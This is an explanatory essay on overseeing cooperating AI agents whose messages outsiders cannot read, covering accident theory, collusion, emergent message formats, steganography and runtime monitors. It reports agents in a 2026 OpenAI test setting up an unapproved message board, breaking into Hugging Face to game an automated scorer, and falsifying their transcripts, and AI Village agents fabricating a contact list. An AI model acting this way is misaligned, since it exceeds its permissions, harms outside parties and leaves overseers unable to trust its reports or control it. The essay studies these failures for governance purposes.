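# Governing groups of cooperating AI agents whose communication outsiders cannot see

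## Tight coupling, hidden messages and the outside overseer

Organisations increasingly run AI agents in groups. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions, observing the results and adjusting, without a person approving each step. Much of the current literature concerns software agents built on large language models (the technology behind AI chatbots), but delivery drones, self-driving cars and trading programs work in a similar way. When several agents share a road, a market or a computer network, each agent's actions affect what the others should do, so they need a way to settle who acts and who gives way. They often settle it among themselves, in messages that nobody outside the group reads and faster than a person could follow. Governing such a group from outside means setting and enforcing limits on its behaviour while seeing only part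 of what produces it.

This discussion uses one invented example throughout. Two delivery firms fly 40 drones over one town. The drones exchange messages to share out routes and keep clear of each other. The public authority responsible for the airspace receives every drone's position once a second but none of the messages.

The authority is the *overseer*, the outside party that sets or enforces limits on the agents. An overseer may be a regulator, an infrastructure owner or a body acting for them. Each firm is an *operator*, the organisation that runs some or all of the agents and answers for them. The drones' *coordination protocol* is the set of rules and message formats they use to decide which drone does what, when, and which gives way. An *operating limit* is a bound on what the agents may do, individually or together, stated in quantities the overseer can measure. "No two drones within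 50 metres of each other" is an operating limit because the overseer can check it from the drones' positions. "Drones must bargain fairly over landing pads" is not, because only the messages would show a breach.

Suppose some of the drones fly in a line at 15 metres per second, 10 metres apart. If one stops suddenly, the drone behind it has two thirds of a second to react. That is less than the interval between two position reports, so the overseer would learn of the collision afterwards. With 150 metres between them, the following drone has ten seconds, and the overseer receives ten reports in that time. The close formation is an example of *tight coupling*, in which one part's action quickly changes what others must do, with little slack or time to correct.

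### Why checking each drone is not enough

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. The theory has two dimensions, coupling and interactive complexity. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists feedback loops, interconnected subsystems and indirect information among the signs of complexity. The signs of tight coupling are processes that cannot wait, steps that work in only one order and a shortage of spare resources.

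The two dimensions vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled, because one failing part brings others down with it, but engineers can readily understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or take back a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's claim is about such systems. Every part of a system can fail, and occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated. People have time to work out what is going on if the coupling is loose, but if it is tight, the failures spread before they can.

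Three Mile Island suffered four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators would have coped easily with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" in the sense that its possibility is built into the design, however rarely it occurs. Checking each component separately does not remove that possibility.

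The overseer in the example could certify all 40 drones one by one and still be exposed to such an accident, because this does not check how the drones interact in any of the 780 pairs they form. Suppose one firm's drones slow down when the satellite signal weakens, and the other firm's drones climb when they meet slow traffic. Each rule is sensible, but on a day of poor reception over the town centre, the two together could crowd one altitude with drones from both fleets, although nothing has broken. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add to Perrow's account that components that work as intended can also interact unsafely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach the same view of software agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study prepared for the Australian government by Gradient Institute, an Australian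 research organisation. They write that agents that each pass their own evaluation can still fail as a system.

A more hopeful school of research, on "high reliability organizations", began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. It studied organisations that do dangerous work under pressure and rarely have serious accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The crews were young and largely inexperienced, half the officers left each year, and the ship had to rebuild its working organisation roughly every eighteen months. Rochlin and colleagues observed that nobody on or off the ship could know every task that safe flying required, yet the Navy performed very well. Researchers in this school credit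 such results to shared safety goals, learning from near misses, backup in people and equipment, and a culture that lets people at both the top and the bottom of the organisation act. According to the abstract of the 1998 reprint, Perrow's idea of normal accidents seems as well grounded in experience as in theory, so the carriers' performance was more a puzzle for his theory than a refutation of it.

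On Perrow's view, the overseer should change the structure by spacing the drones out, simplifying how the fleets interact or cutting their number, because asking the firms to try harder will not be enough. It should refuse permission if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. On the Berkeley view, the overseer should look at how operators train staff, what they do after a near miss and whether someone close to the trouble has the authority to halt flights. That is reasonable advice for an overseer with access to the firm, but one that receives only the drones' positions cannot tell whether an operator has avoided accidents through care or luck.

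Dulac and colleagues criticize both. They argue that air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's main cases, is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Aircraft carriers can also delay or divert planes, at least in peacetime. If so, these cases support Perrow. But Dulac and colleagues also argue that he was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices, which add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Decoupling adds no such parts, and it doesn't require engineers to foresee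 every cause of trouble, just as a shipping line can provide lifeboats without predicting why a ship will sink.

This last argument is the most useful one for an overseer who cannot read the messages. The overseer can see the slack between drones from their positions, and that slack protects against accidents whose causes the overseer will never discover. Perrow says that separation rules and narrow routes made air traffic somewhat less tightly coupled. Drones that keep further apart make fewer deliveries, and how much efficiency to give up for safety is partly a political choice. Ordinary inspection is still needed alongside spacing because, by Perrow's count, component failures cause far more accidents than unforeseen interactions do. He classes neither the Bhopal chemical disaster nor Chernobyl as a system accident.

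Another difficulty is who should make decisions in an emergency. Perrow argues that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but that complexity calls for local control, because only those close to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. In the drone example, the overseer can see all 40 positions, perhaps more completely than either firm, but the operators and their drones have the information that would explain them.

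### What the overseer can and cannot see

"Visibility" covers at least four separate things, and an overseer may have one without the next.

| What the overseer sees | In the drone example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Drone 7 slows and drone 22 crosses in front of it | Whether the two arranged this or drone 7 simply reacted |
| The existence of messages | The two drones exchanged radio signals just beforehand | What the signals meant |
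| The content of messages | Drone 22 asked for priority and drone 7 agreed | Why drone 7 agreed |
| The reasons behind them | Drone 7's planning record gives its lighter load as the reason | Whether the record matches the process that produced the decision |

The overseer of the 40 drones can see only the top row. Everything below it is *unobservable interaction*, meaning an exchange or mutual adjustment between agents that the overseer cannot see or cannot interpret, although its effects may be visible. An overseer might have a full copy of the radio traffic and still be unable to interpret it, if the drones use a compressed code that only their own software can decode.

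An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest information to obtain, even with full access. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can store that text. Reid and colleagues note that this reasoning does not always match the strategy the model then follows, but they still count it among the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions.

A lack of messages between agents also doesn't show that they are acting independently. Their behaviour can become synchronised when they respond to the same signals or to each other's visible actions. Reid and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, to which algorithmic trading contributed, as a warning about feedback between automated systems. If both drone firms subscribe to the same weather service, a single bad forecast could send all 40 drones towards the same sheltered street.

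### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents' goals affect what might go wrong behind their visible actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by those goals and by whether the agents' cooperation is desirable.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the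 special training. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real fleets would collide, but the experiment shows that two agents can each follow a correct rule and together block an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources. Drones flying close together fall under that exception.

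Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* broadly, for any case where agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the rest. The drone firms, for example, might each send more drones along the short river route because the other does, so that every parcel arrives late. In GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues cite, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most capable models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because the problem comes from the agents' goals.

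*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at somebody else's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose where there were few competitors. Hammond and colleagues put the rise at 28 per cent where two stations competed, while Reid and colleagues give roughly 36 per cent for markets of two or three. According to Reid and colleagues, the algorithms had no explicit communication channel.

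An overseer who watches the drones' positions can detect some of these failures more easily than others. Miscoordination produces near misses, and conflict over the river route produces a visible queue, but collusion may look like good order. If the two fleets quietly split the town, with one serving the east and the other the west, the drones stay well apart and meet every separation limit, but customers on each side lose their choice of firm.

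### Whom the overseer can reach

An overseer also needs someone to whom a limit applies. Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by the least amount of governance that any two interacting agents share. They had language-model agents in mind and took the standpoint of the organisation deploying them, so applying the tiers to drones and to an outside overseer extends their scheme.

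Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If a single firm flew all 40 drones, it could read every message, alter any drone's software and ground the fleet. The overseer would still see only the drones' positions, but it could demand the rest of the information from one firm that was able to supply it.

The two-firm town is an example of *federated governance*, in which several organisations deploy agents under a shared framework. Reid and colleagues divide the framework into an agreement, which sets out obligations and liability, and common infrastructure such as message formats and identity systems. They compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national air traffic systems and is routine because international rules cover both. The overseer has less reach here, because neither firm can inspect the other's agents or ground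 all 40 drones. Each firm also keeps its own logs, so unless the framework provides for combining them, an overseer investigating why drones 7 and 22 nearly collided will get two partial accounts.

In *open environments*, agents deal with strangers and no central body governs them all. An operator can restrict its agents to a narrow set of actions and trust nobody, or it can let them deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The infrastructure for the second option is not yet widely established, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The summary describes how such infrastructure can be abused through a Sybil attack, in which a single agent poses as many and vouches for itself. An operator can also enter this tier unintentionally. Reid and colleagues caution that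 a service built for human customers becomes a different kind of service once a customer sends an AI agent instead.

The open case would be a 41st drone over the town that belongs to neither firm and does not use their protocol. The overseer may have legal authority over the airspace and may even receive the drone's position. But if the operator is unknown, the overseer can't ask anyone for the drone's messages or order anyone to land it.

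## How coordination between agents goes out of sight

An overseer can lose sight of agents' coordination in five ways. Firms may encrypt what their agents send each other. Agents may settle on a message format of their own, or exchange the numbers inside their models instead of text. They may communicate over a channel that nobody approved, or adjust to each other without sending anything. In most of the documented cases, firms wanted to protect business data or engineers wanted to save money and time, and nobody was trying to hide from a regulator. The authority could therefore become unable to follow how the two drone firms' agents coordinate, even if both firms behave honestly.

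### Private channels between firms

Internet traffic is normally encrypted. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system the team built to let language-model agents from different makers talk to each other. Agora runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that ordinary websites use, so someone watching the network can tell that two machines exchanged data, when, and roughly how much, but cannot read it.

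Firms often have good reasons to keep their agents' messages private. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns of suspicious behaviour but not customer data. Rival banks would be unlikely to have joined if they had to share that data, and an overseer who insisted on reading everything might have ended a useful service. The drone firms' messages would also contain private information, such as customers' addresses and hints about each firm's costs.

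Encryption between firms also leaves an overseer more evidence than the other four routes do, because the messages still exist in readable form at both ends. An overseer with the legal power to demand them can get both copies and compare them, although only after the event.

Agents from different firms are only starting to deal directly with each other. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators, according to Reid and colleagues. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers, whose negotiators are also mostly human. A human negotiator can at least tell an overseer what terms were discussed.

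### Formats that agents devise

Operators pay for every word that a language model reads or writes, so agents that constantly converse in English are expensive. Marro and colleagues wanted a message system that could handle any subject, cost little to run and take little work to adopt. They argue that no single format does all three. English can handle any subject, and every language model already knows it, but each message requires a costly call to the model and can be misunderstood. A fixed format is cheap to run and precise, but a programmer has to write software for each one. Their system, Agora, lets agents use English for rare exchanges and devise fixed formats for common ones.

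In a small demonstration, one agent handled bookings for a London tour company and another supplied weather forecasts. They first communicated in English. As the cost added up, the booking agent checked whether the weather agent already supported a suitable format, found none and proposed one. After a few rounds, with no human involvement, they agreed that the request would contain a place and a date, and that the reply would contain the temperature, the millimetres of rain and one of four words for the weather. Each agent then wrote a short program for its own side, and the programs exchanged the data from then on without using the language models. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, against an average of 2 cents for one exchange in English, so the format had paid for itself by the third use.

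The agents record such an agreement in a "protocol document", a plain-text description of the format. They identify it by a hash, a short code computed from the document's text, so no central body has to issue names or numbers. Every message carries the hash and at least one address where the recipient can fetch the document. Agents can pass documents on, so two agents with no previous contact can use a format that others devised. If a program fails, the agents go back to English.

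Marro and colleagues then ran 100 agents, built on three language models. Fifteen offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and restaurant meals, and 85 acted as assistants making requests. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English, and the agents called the language models less often as formats spread. To deliver a meal, an assistant contacted a restaurant, the restaurant contacted a delivery service, and the delivery service asked a traffic service about the roads. Each agent knew only about its immediate contacts, so an overseer who questioned any one of them would have learned about only part of the arrangement.

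The system's own designers ran this demonstration with invented requests, and the agents organised less of it than the word "emergent" in the paper suggests. The designers set up the connections by hand and told agents which others offered which service. They also compared Agora with a network that used English for everything, whereas a real firm would probably have programmed its busiest exchanges in advance. Even so, a saving of nearly 80 per cent is a strong reason, unrelated to secrecy, to let agents devise their own formats.

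Later work treats the design as an established option. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols, describes Agora's agents as moving gradually from free conversation to fully specified exchanges. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) covers Agora alongside three other protocols and notes that agents can modify the formats as well as negotiate them, again with no central authority. Agents may not even need to negotiate. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of language models arrived at shared conventions with nobody in charge and developed collective biases in the process.

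Anyone who has the protocol document can still read a format of this kind. If the drones replaced "I have a heavy load, may I go first?" with a two-character code, the authority could look the code up, as long as the firms had kept the document and the drones had not since switched to another protocol.

### Legibility collapse

Reid and colleagues use the term *legibility collapse* for the point at which looking things up no longer works. Agents' coordination drifts from ordinary language towards formats that people cannot interpret without special tools. One cause is efficiency, since shorter messages use fewer resources. Another is habit, as a shorthand that happens to work spreads through a population of agents and becomes the norm. Neither cause involves an attempt to avoid oversight.

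The risk is greatest in open environments, where nobody is responsible for keeping messages readable, so the drift goes unchecked. Reid and colleagues add that readability can be lost gradually and without anyone noticing. An operator may store complete logs for months, and an investigator may discover only after an accident that nobody can read them.

A second, less innocent form of drift is steganography, in which agents hide signals inside text that looks ordinary. This may arise if agents do better when their overseers do not understand them. Oversight can itself cause this. If an operator penalises agents in training whenever a monitor flags their messages, the agents may learn to write messages the monitor does not flag. Reid and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep monitors' scores and the content of the messages out of any training signal.

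They also suggest requiring agents to attach a readable explanation to whatever they hand over, but warn that the explanation may not match the agents' real reasoning. The drone authority would have the same doubt if each drone submitted an English sentence with its coded message.

Reid and colleagues present legibility collapse as possible, but do not claim to have observed it from start to finish. They are concerned because today's readability is partly luck. Language models reason and communicate in human language because they learned from human writing, but developers now train them for other things, such as finishing long tasks quickly. Messages would stay readable through that training only if developers chose to protect readability, and a developer that did so alone might be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

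### Exchanging internal states instead of text

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through many layers of calculation, and produces words only at the end. Sending a written message from one model to another takes time and loses detail, because the first model has to convert its activations into text and the second has to compute new ones from that text.

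In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li had models communicate through their activations instead of sentences. They paused one model partway through its calculation, combined its activations with those of a second model, and let the first continue from the result. On coordination games and reasoning tests, this method performed up to 27 per cent better than exchanging English, with less than a quarter of the computation. The 27 per cent is the best result, not a typical one, but the method's appeal to engineers is obvious.

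A complete recording of the exchange would give an overseer thousands of numbers whose meaning depends on the two models involved. These are harder to interpret than an unfamiliar format. No protocol document exists to translate them, because nobody, including the operator, has specified what they mean.

Combining activations requires access to the inside of both models, so an engineer has to build the connection on purpose. This limits how far the practice can spread, because it is easy within one firm but much harder between two competitors, who would have to open their models to each other. An operator would know whether its agents exchange anything other than text or documented formats, though it would not know about every kind of hidden coordination. An overseer could therefore learn a good deal by asking each operator about these exchanges.

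### Adjustment without messages

Agents can influence one another by changing their shared environment. Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, an experiment in which language-model agents each have a computer and an email account and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system instead of reporting that there was no such list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there were none. After the first request, the mistake spread through the file rather than through conversation, so someone reading only the chat would have struggled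 to see why the agents were so sure.

Rival firms' programs can also adjust to each other using only the prices on display, as the pricing software at German petrol stations appears to have done. Germany requires stations to report every price change to a public database, so researchers have an almost complete record of what each station charged and when. In their 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used this record to study how the software affected competition.

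The researchers first had to work out which stations used the software, because no list existed. They looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. A station that shifted on several of these measures at about the same time had probably adopted an algorithm.

The second difficulty was that stations choose whether to adopt. A station might buy the software because its local market was already changing, which would make the software appear to cause a rise in profits that would have happened anyway. The four economists addressed this by using brand-level decisions, because a station is more likely to adopt when its head office is introducing the software across the chain, regardless of local market conditions.

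Stations with no competitor nearby earned no higher margins after adopting. Where two stations competed and only one adopted, margins did not change either. Where both adopted, margins rose by 28 per cent, beginning only about a year after the second station adopted.

This pattern is more informative than the size of the rise. If the software were just better at setting prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. A gain that appears only when both rivals use algorithms, and only after a long delay, fits *tacit collusion*, in which competitors come to keep prices high by observing each other's actions, without ever discussing it. The delay would have given the programs time to learn that undercutting a rival brought a quick response and no lasting benefit.

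The evidence is still indirect, because Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software and had to infer adoption from the stations' behaviour. Two neighbouring stations may have bought the software from the same supplier, and the supplier's design, rather than gradual learning, could then explain part of the effect.

Like the drone authority, the German authorities had a detailed and prompt record of every action. Access to messages would not have helped them if none were sent. Economists needed several years of data and a comparison between different kinds of market to show that anything was wrong. The drone authority would have the same difficulty showing that the two fleets had split the town between them.

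### A channel nobody approved: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

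Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks searched for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

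About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as honest, rather than to get the answers, which they had already found a way to produce. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and gave helping their "peers" as one reason to go ahead.

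The agents also developed a way of working together that nobody had given them. They used terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work on shared systems, although this sometimes failed and some disputes turned into conflict. One agent, acting as a coordinator, handed out hundreds of jobs. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. It issued about 20 per cent of all assignments on the board on 9 July, but only about 5 per cent on 11 July, because it had become less active and other large coordinators had appeared around the attack. Wijk and colleagues call these percentages uncertain, since they depend on two different ways of counting assignments. If they are roughly right, an overseer who kept watching the most important agent from 9 July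 would have been watching a minor one two days later.

Several of the routes overlapped here. The agents used an unapproved channel and devised a format for it, with labels for the message type and the intended recipient. Many entries were long strings of capitals and abbreviations. The words were mostly English, but Wijk and colleagues found them hard to interpret without a lot of context, which is an early and mild version of what Reid and colleagues fear. Besides the board, agents had set up another channel about five hours earlier, and some passed files through outside services.

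OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. In its report, OpenAI suggests that the models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off, and that training then rewarded it. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This account of the cause is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

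### How long OpenAI took to notice

The answer depends on which board and which moment of discovery one counts. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a file | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents were using such notes as a message board | An internal team saw an agent using it |
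| 27 June | Agents in a security test explored the internal network | An alert led staff to a message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use brought down the shared service | Staff found a serious break-in and took the service offline |
| 8 July | Agents started a new board after testing resumed | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the test |
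| 20 July | Testing was still under way | Staff linked their agents to the attack and stopped the test |

The alert came 11 days after the first message on the July board, and staff needed one more day to connect their agents with Hugging Face. OpenAI first saw such messages two weeks after the note of 12 May and understood where they had led ten weeks after the note.

The alerts came from agents' visible actions, not from reading their messages. A security tool detected unusual network activity on 27 June and unusual use of access credentials on 19 July, and both times people then traced the activity back to the test. This is fairly encouraging for an overseer who can only watch actions.

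At the time of the June alert, staff knew that agents were using a message board to move around the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July that the board existed or that the communication mattered. It concedes that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, more bluntly describes the company's monitoring as inadequate. The company's bigger problem in June was failing to understand what a channel between supposedly isolated agents could lead to, rather than failing to see the channel.

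Hugging Face, as an outside party, saw what was happening to its own systems but could not see the agents' planning. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not yet know that it was the source of the break-in.

### What it took to reconstruct the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Three people could not read that much, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using free computing credits from OpenAI that they estimate were worth $400,000.

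The investigators' first visit was meant to be the only one, but the selection of fewer than 300 transcripts they had then would not have been enough. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 more, chosen by searching for agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped. With the additional transcripts, the investigators substantially revised and expanded their account.

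The agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the investigators do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

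Agents had falsified some part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts (at least 96). Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot, but they could not exclude subtler ones, because a successful falsification might leave no evidence. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs on which its graders and monitors rely. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the investigators and the monitors were using different records.

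Most transcripts were also incomplete, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board. That is a very good record for most purposes, but an overseer trying to establish which agent caused particular damage might still find that the decisive action was in a missing or altered part.

### How far the case carries over

OpenAI was both operator and overseer, and it owned the models, the service that the agents turned into a message board and nearly all the logs. Once it understood the problem, it could shut down the test, disable the board and give investigators the agents' private reasoning without asking another firm's permission. It also set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart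 from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. In the two-firm town, each firm would hold half of the record, and the authority would hold only the positions.

The 11 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long an outside overseer would take to act. An overseer that depended on the operators' records could take much longer, while one that watched for harm at its own boundary, as Hugging Face did, could act sooner, but only after the harm had begun.

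The conditions were unusual too. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do at full strength. The main model was a research prototype trained to be persistent, and many of its tasks had no honest solution. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. That figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. It covers only break-ins, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would start talking to each other if they came across a shared place to leave a note.

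## Which rules can be enforced without seeing the messages

An overseer that cannot read the agents' messages can still fully enforce some rules, but no amount of computing power would let it enforce others. Computer scientists and control engineers have worked out fairly precisely which rules are enforceable. This depends on the form of the rule and on which events the overseer can see and prevent.

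### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to watch a system step by step and halt it before any step that would break the rule. Firewalls and operating systems' file-access controls work this way. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any breach of it shows in a finite record of one run, meaning one history of the system from start to finish.

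"Never closer than 150 metres" is a safety property. The overseer can judge each day from that day's record alone, a breach happens at a definite moment, and nothing the drones do later can undo it. Schneider's proof depends on all three features. The monitor observes only the current run, so the rule cannot depend on other runs. It cannot predict how the run will continue, so the rule cannot let later events make up for a breach. And it must detect a breach after a finite number of steps, or it would never act.

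The rule "every parcel eventually arrives" lacks the last feature, because a parcel that is three hours late may still arrive, so no finite record proves a breach. A deadline of 40 minutes turns the rule into a safety property, but the overseer still cannot enforce it by halting drones, which would only delay the parcel further. Schneider makes this point with a limit on how many seconds a computer user may wait for a resource. Time keeps passing after a monitor stops a program, so some safety properties are unenforceable too.

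Keeping drones apart raises a similar difficulty. Schneider assumes that a halted system takes no further steps, but a drone ordered to stop keeps moving for a while. An overseer must therefore act while two drones are still more than 150 metres apart, at a distance it has to calculate. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine the theory for such cases by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

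Safety properties are easy to administer. An overseer can enforce several at once by running a separate monitor for each. An operator also cannot break one by restricting what its agents can do. If a fleet keeps its distance in every possible run, it will still do so after the operator removes some manoeuvres from the software. For the same reason, the overseer can always replace a rule with a stricter one that implies it. However, the stricter rule may forbid harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case it ensures perfect safety by grounding the whole fleet.

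### Monitors that can change what agents do

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied a more powerful monitor that can suppress or insert individual actions as well as halt a system. They proved that these extra abilities let it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose the drones book landing pads electronically, and the rule is that a drone must eventually use or release every pad it books. No finite record can prove a breach, because the drone might still release the pad later. Halting the drone would leave the pad booked. A monitor that can insert actions can enforce the rule by cancelling any booking that has been idle for ten minutes.

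Monitors can enforce the widest range of rules when they can delay actions. A monitor that could delay every action until it had established that the whole sequence was acceptable could enforce all safety properties and many other rules. This method suits transactions better than physical movements, because a booking request can wait a few seconds without harm but a drone that has lost a motor cannot. It still has some use with physical equipment. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies a restricted form of it, in a mathematical model, to industrial controllers that attackers may have compromised. This is similar to runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked mechanism overrides a complex system when that system nears a limit.

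An outside overseer has these powers only if someone builds them in. The authority in the example cannot cancel a booking unless the booking system accepts its instructions.

### Why "never share plans with a rival" is different

Suppose the authority tries to prevent collusion by forbidding the firms to share their plans with each other. It cannot read their messages, and even a complete recording of one day's messages and flights might not be enough to enforce the rule, because a firm can pass on information without sending anything that looks like a message. For example, a drone could circle twice after take-off to signal that its firm will serve the east of the town. The authority wants each firm's flights not to depend on the other's private plans, and a single day's record does not show whether they do.

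Suppose that on Tuesday the first firm plans to serve the east, and the second firm's drones all go west. The second firm may have learned of the plan, or it may just have had orders from the west. To find out, the authority would have to know where those drones would have gone that day, with the same orders and weather, if the first firm had planned something else.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, made this distinction exact. Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. An ordinary rule, which they call a trace property, is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system obeys it if all its runs are in P (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it if T is one of those sets (T ∈ H). Their leading example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule. It requires that deleting the commands of users with access to secrets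 does not change what other users observe. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system can also produce the same run without those commands.

Two runs are sometimes enough to prove a breach. If the second firm's flights are supposed to depend only on its own orders and the weather, the authority could look for two days with identical orders and weather but different flights. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of rule 2-safety. But if the planning software makes random choices, the flights may have differed by chance. For a large class of information rules that tolerate such unpredictability, Clarkson and Schneider prove that no finite set of runs can establish a breach, because the system might be capable of further runs that would make the observed ones consistent with the rule.

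In their theory, the observer can also reset the system and run it again. An overseer with a copy of the firm's software could do that in a simulator, but could not rerun real events. A comparison over several years, like the one for German petrol stations, can support a finding of probable collusion long afterwards, but an overseer cannot use it to decide when to step in.

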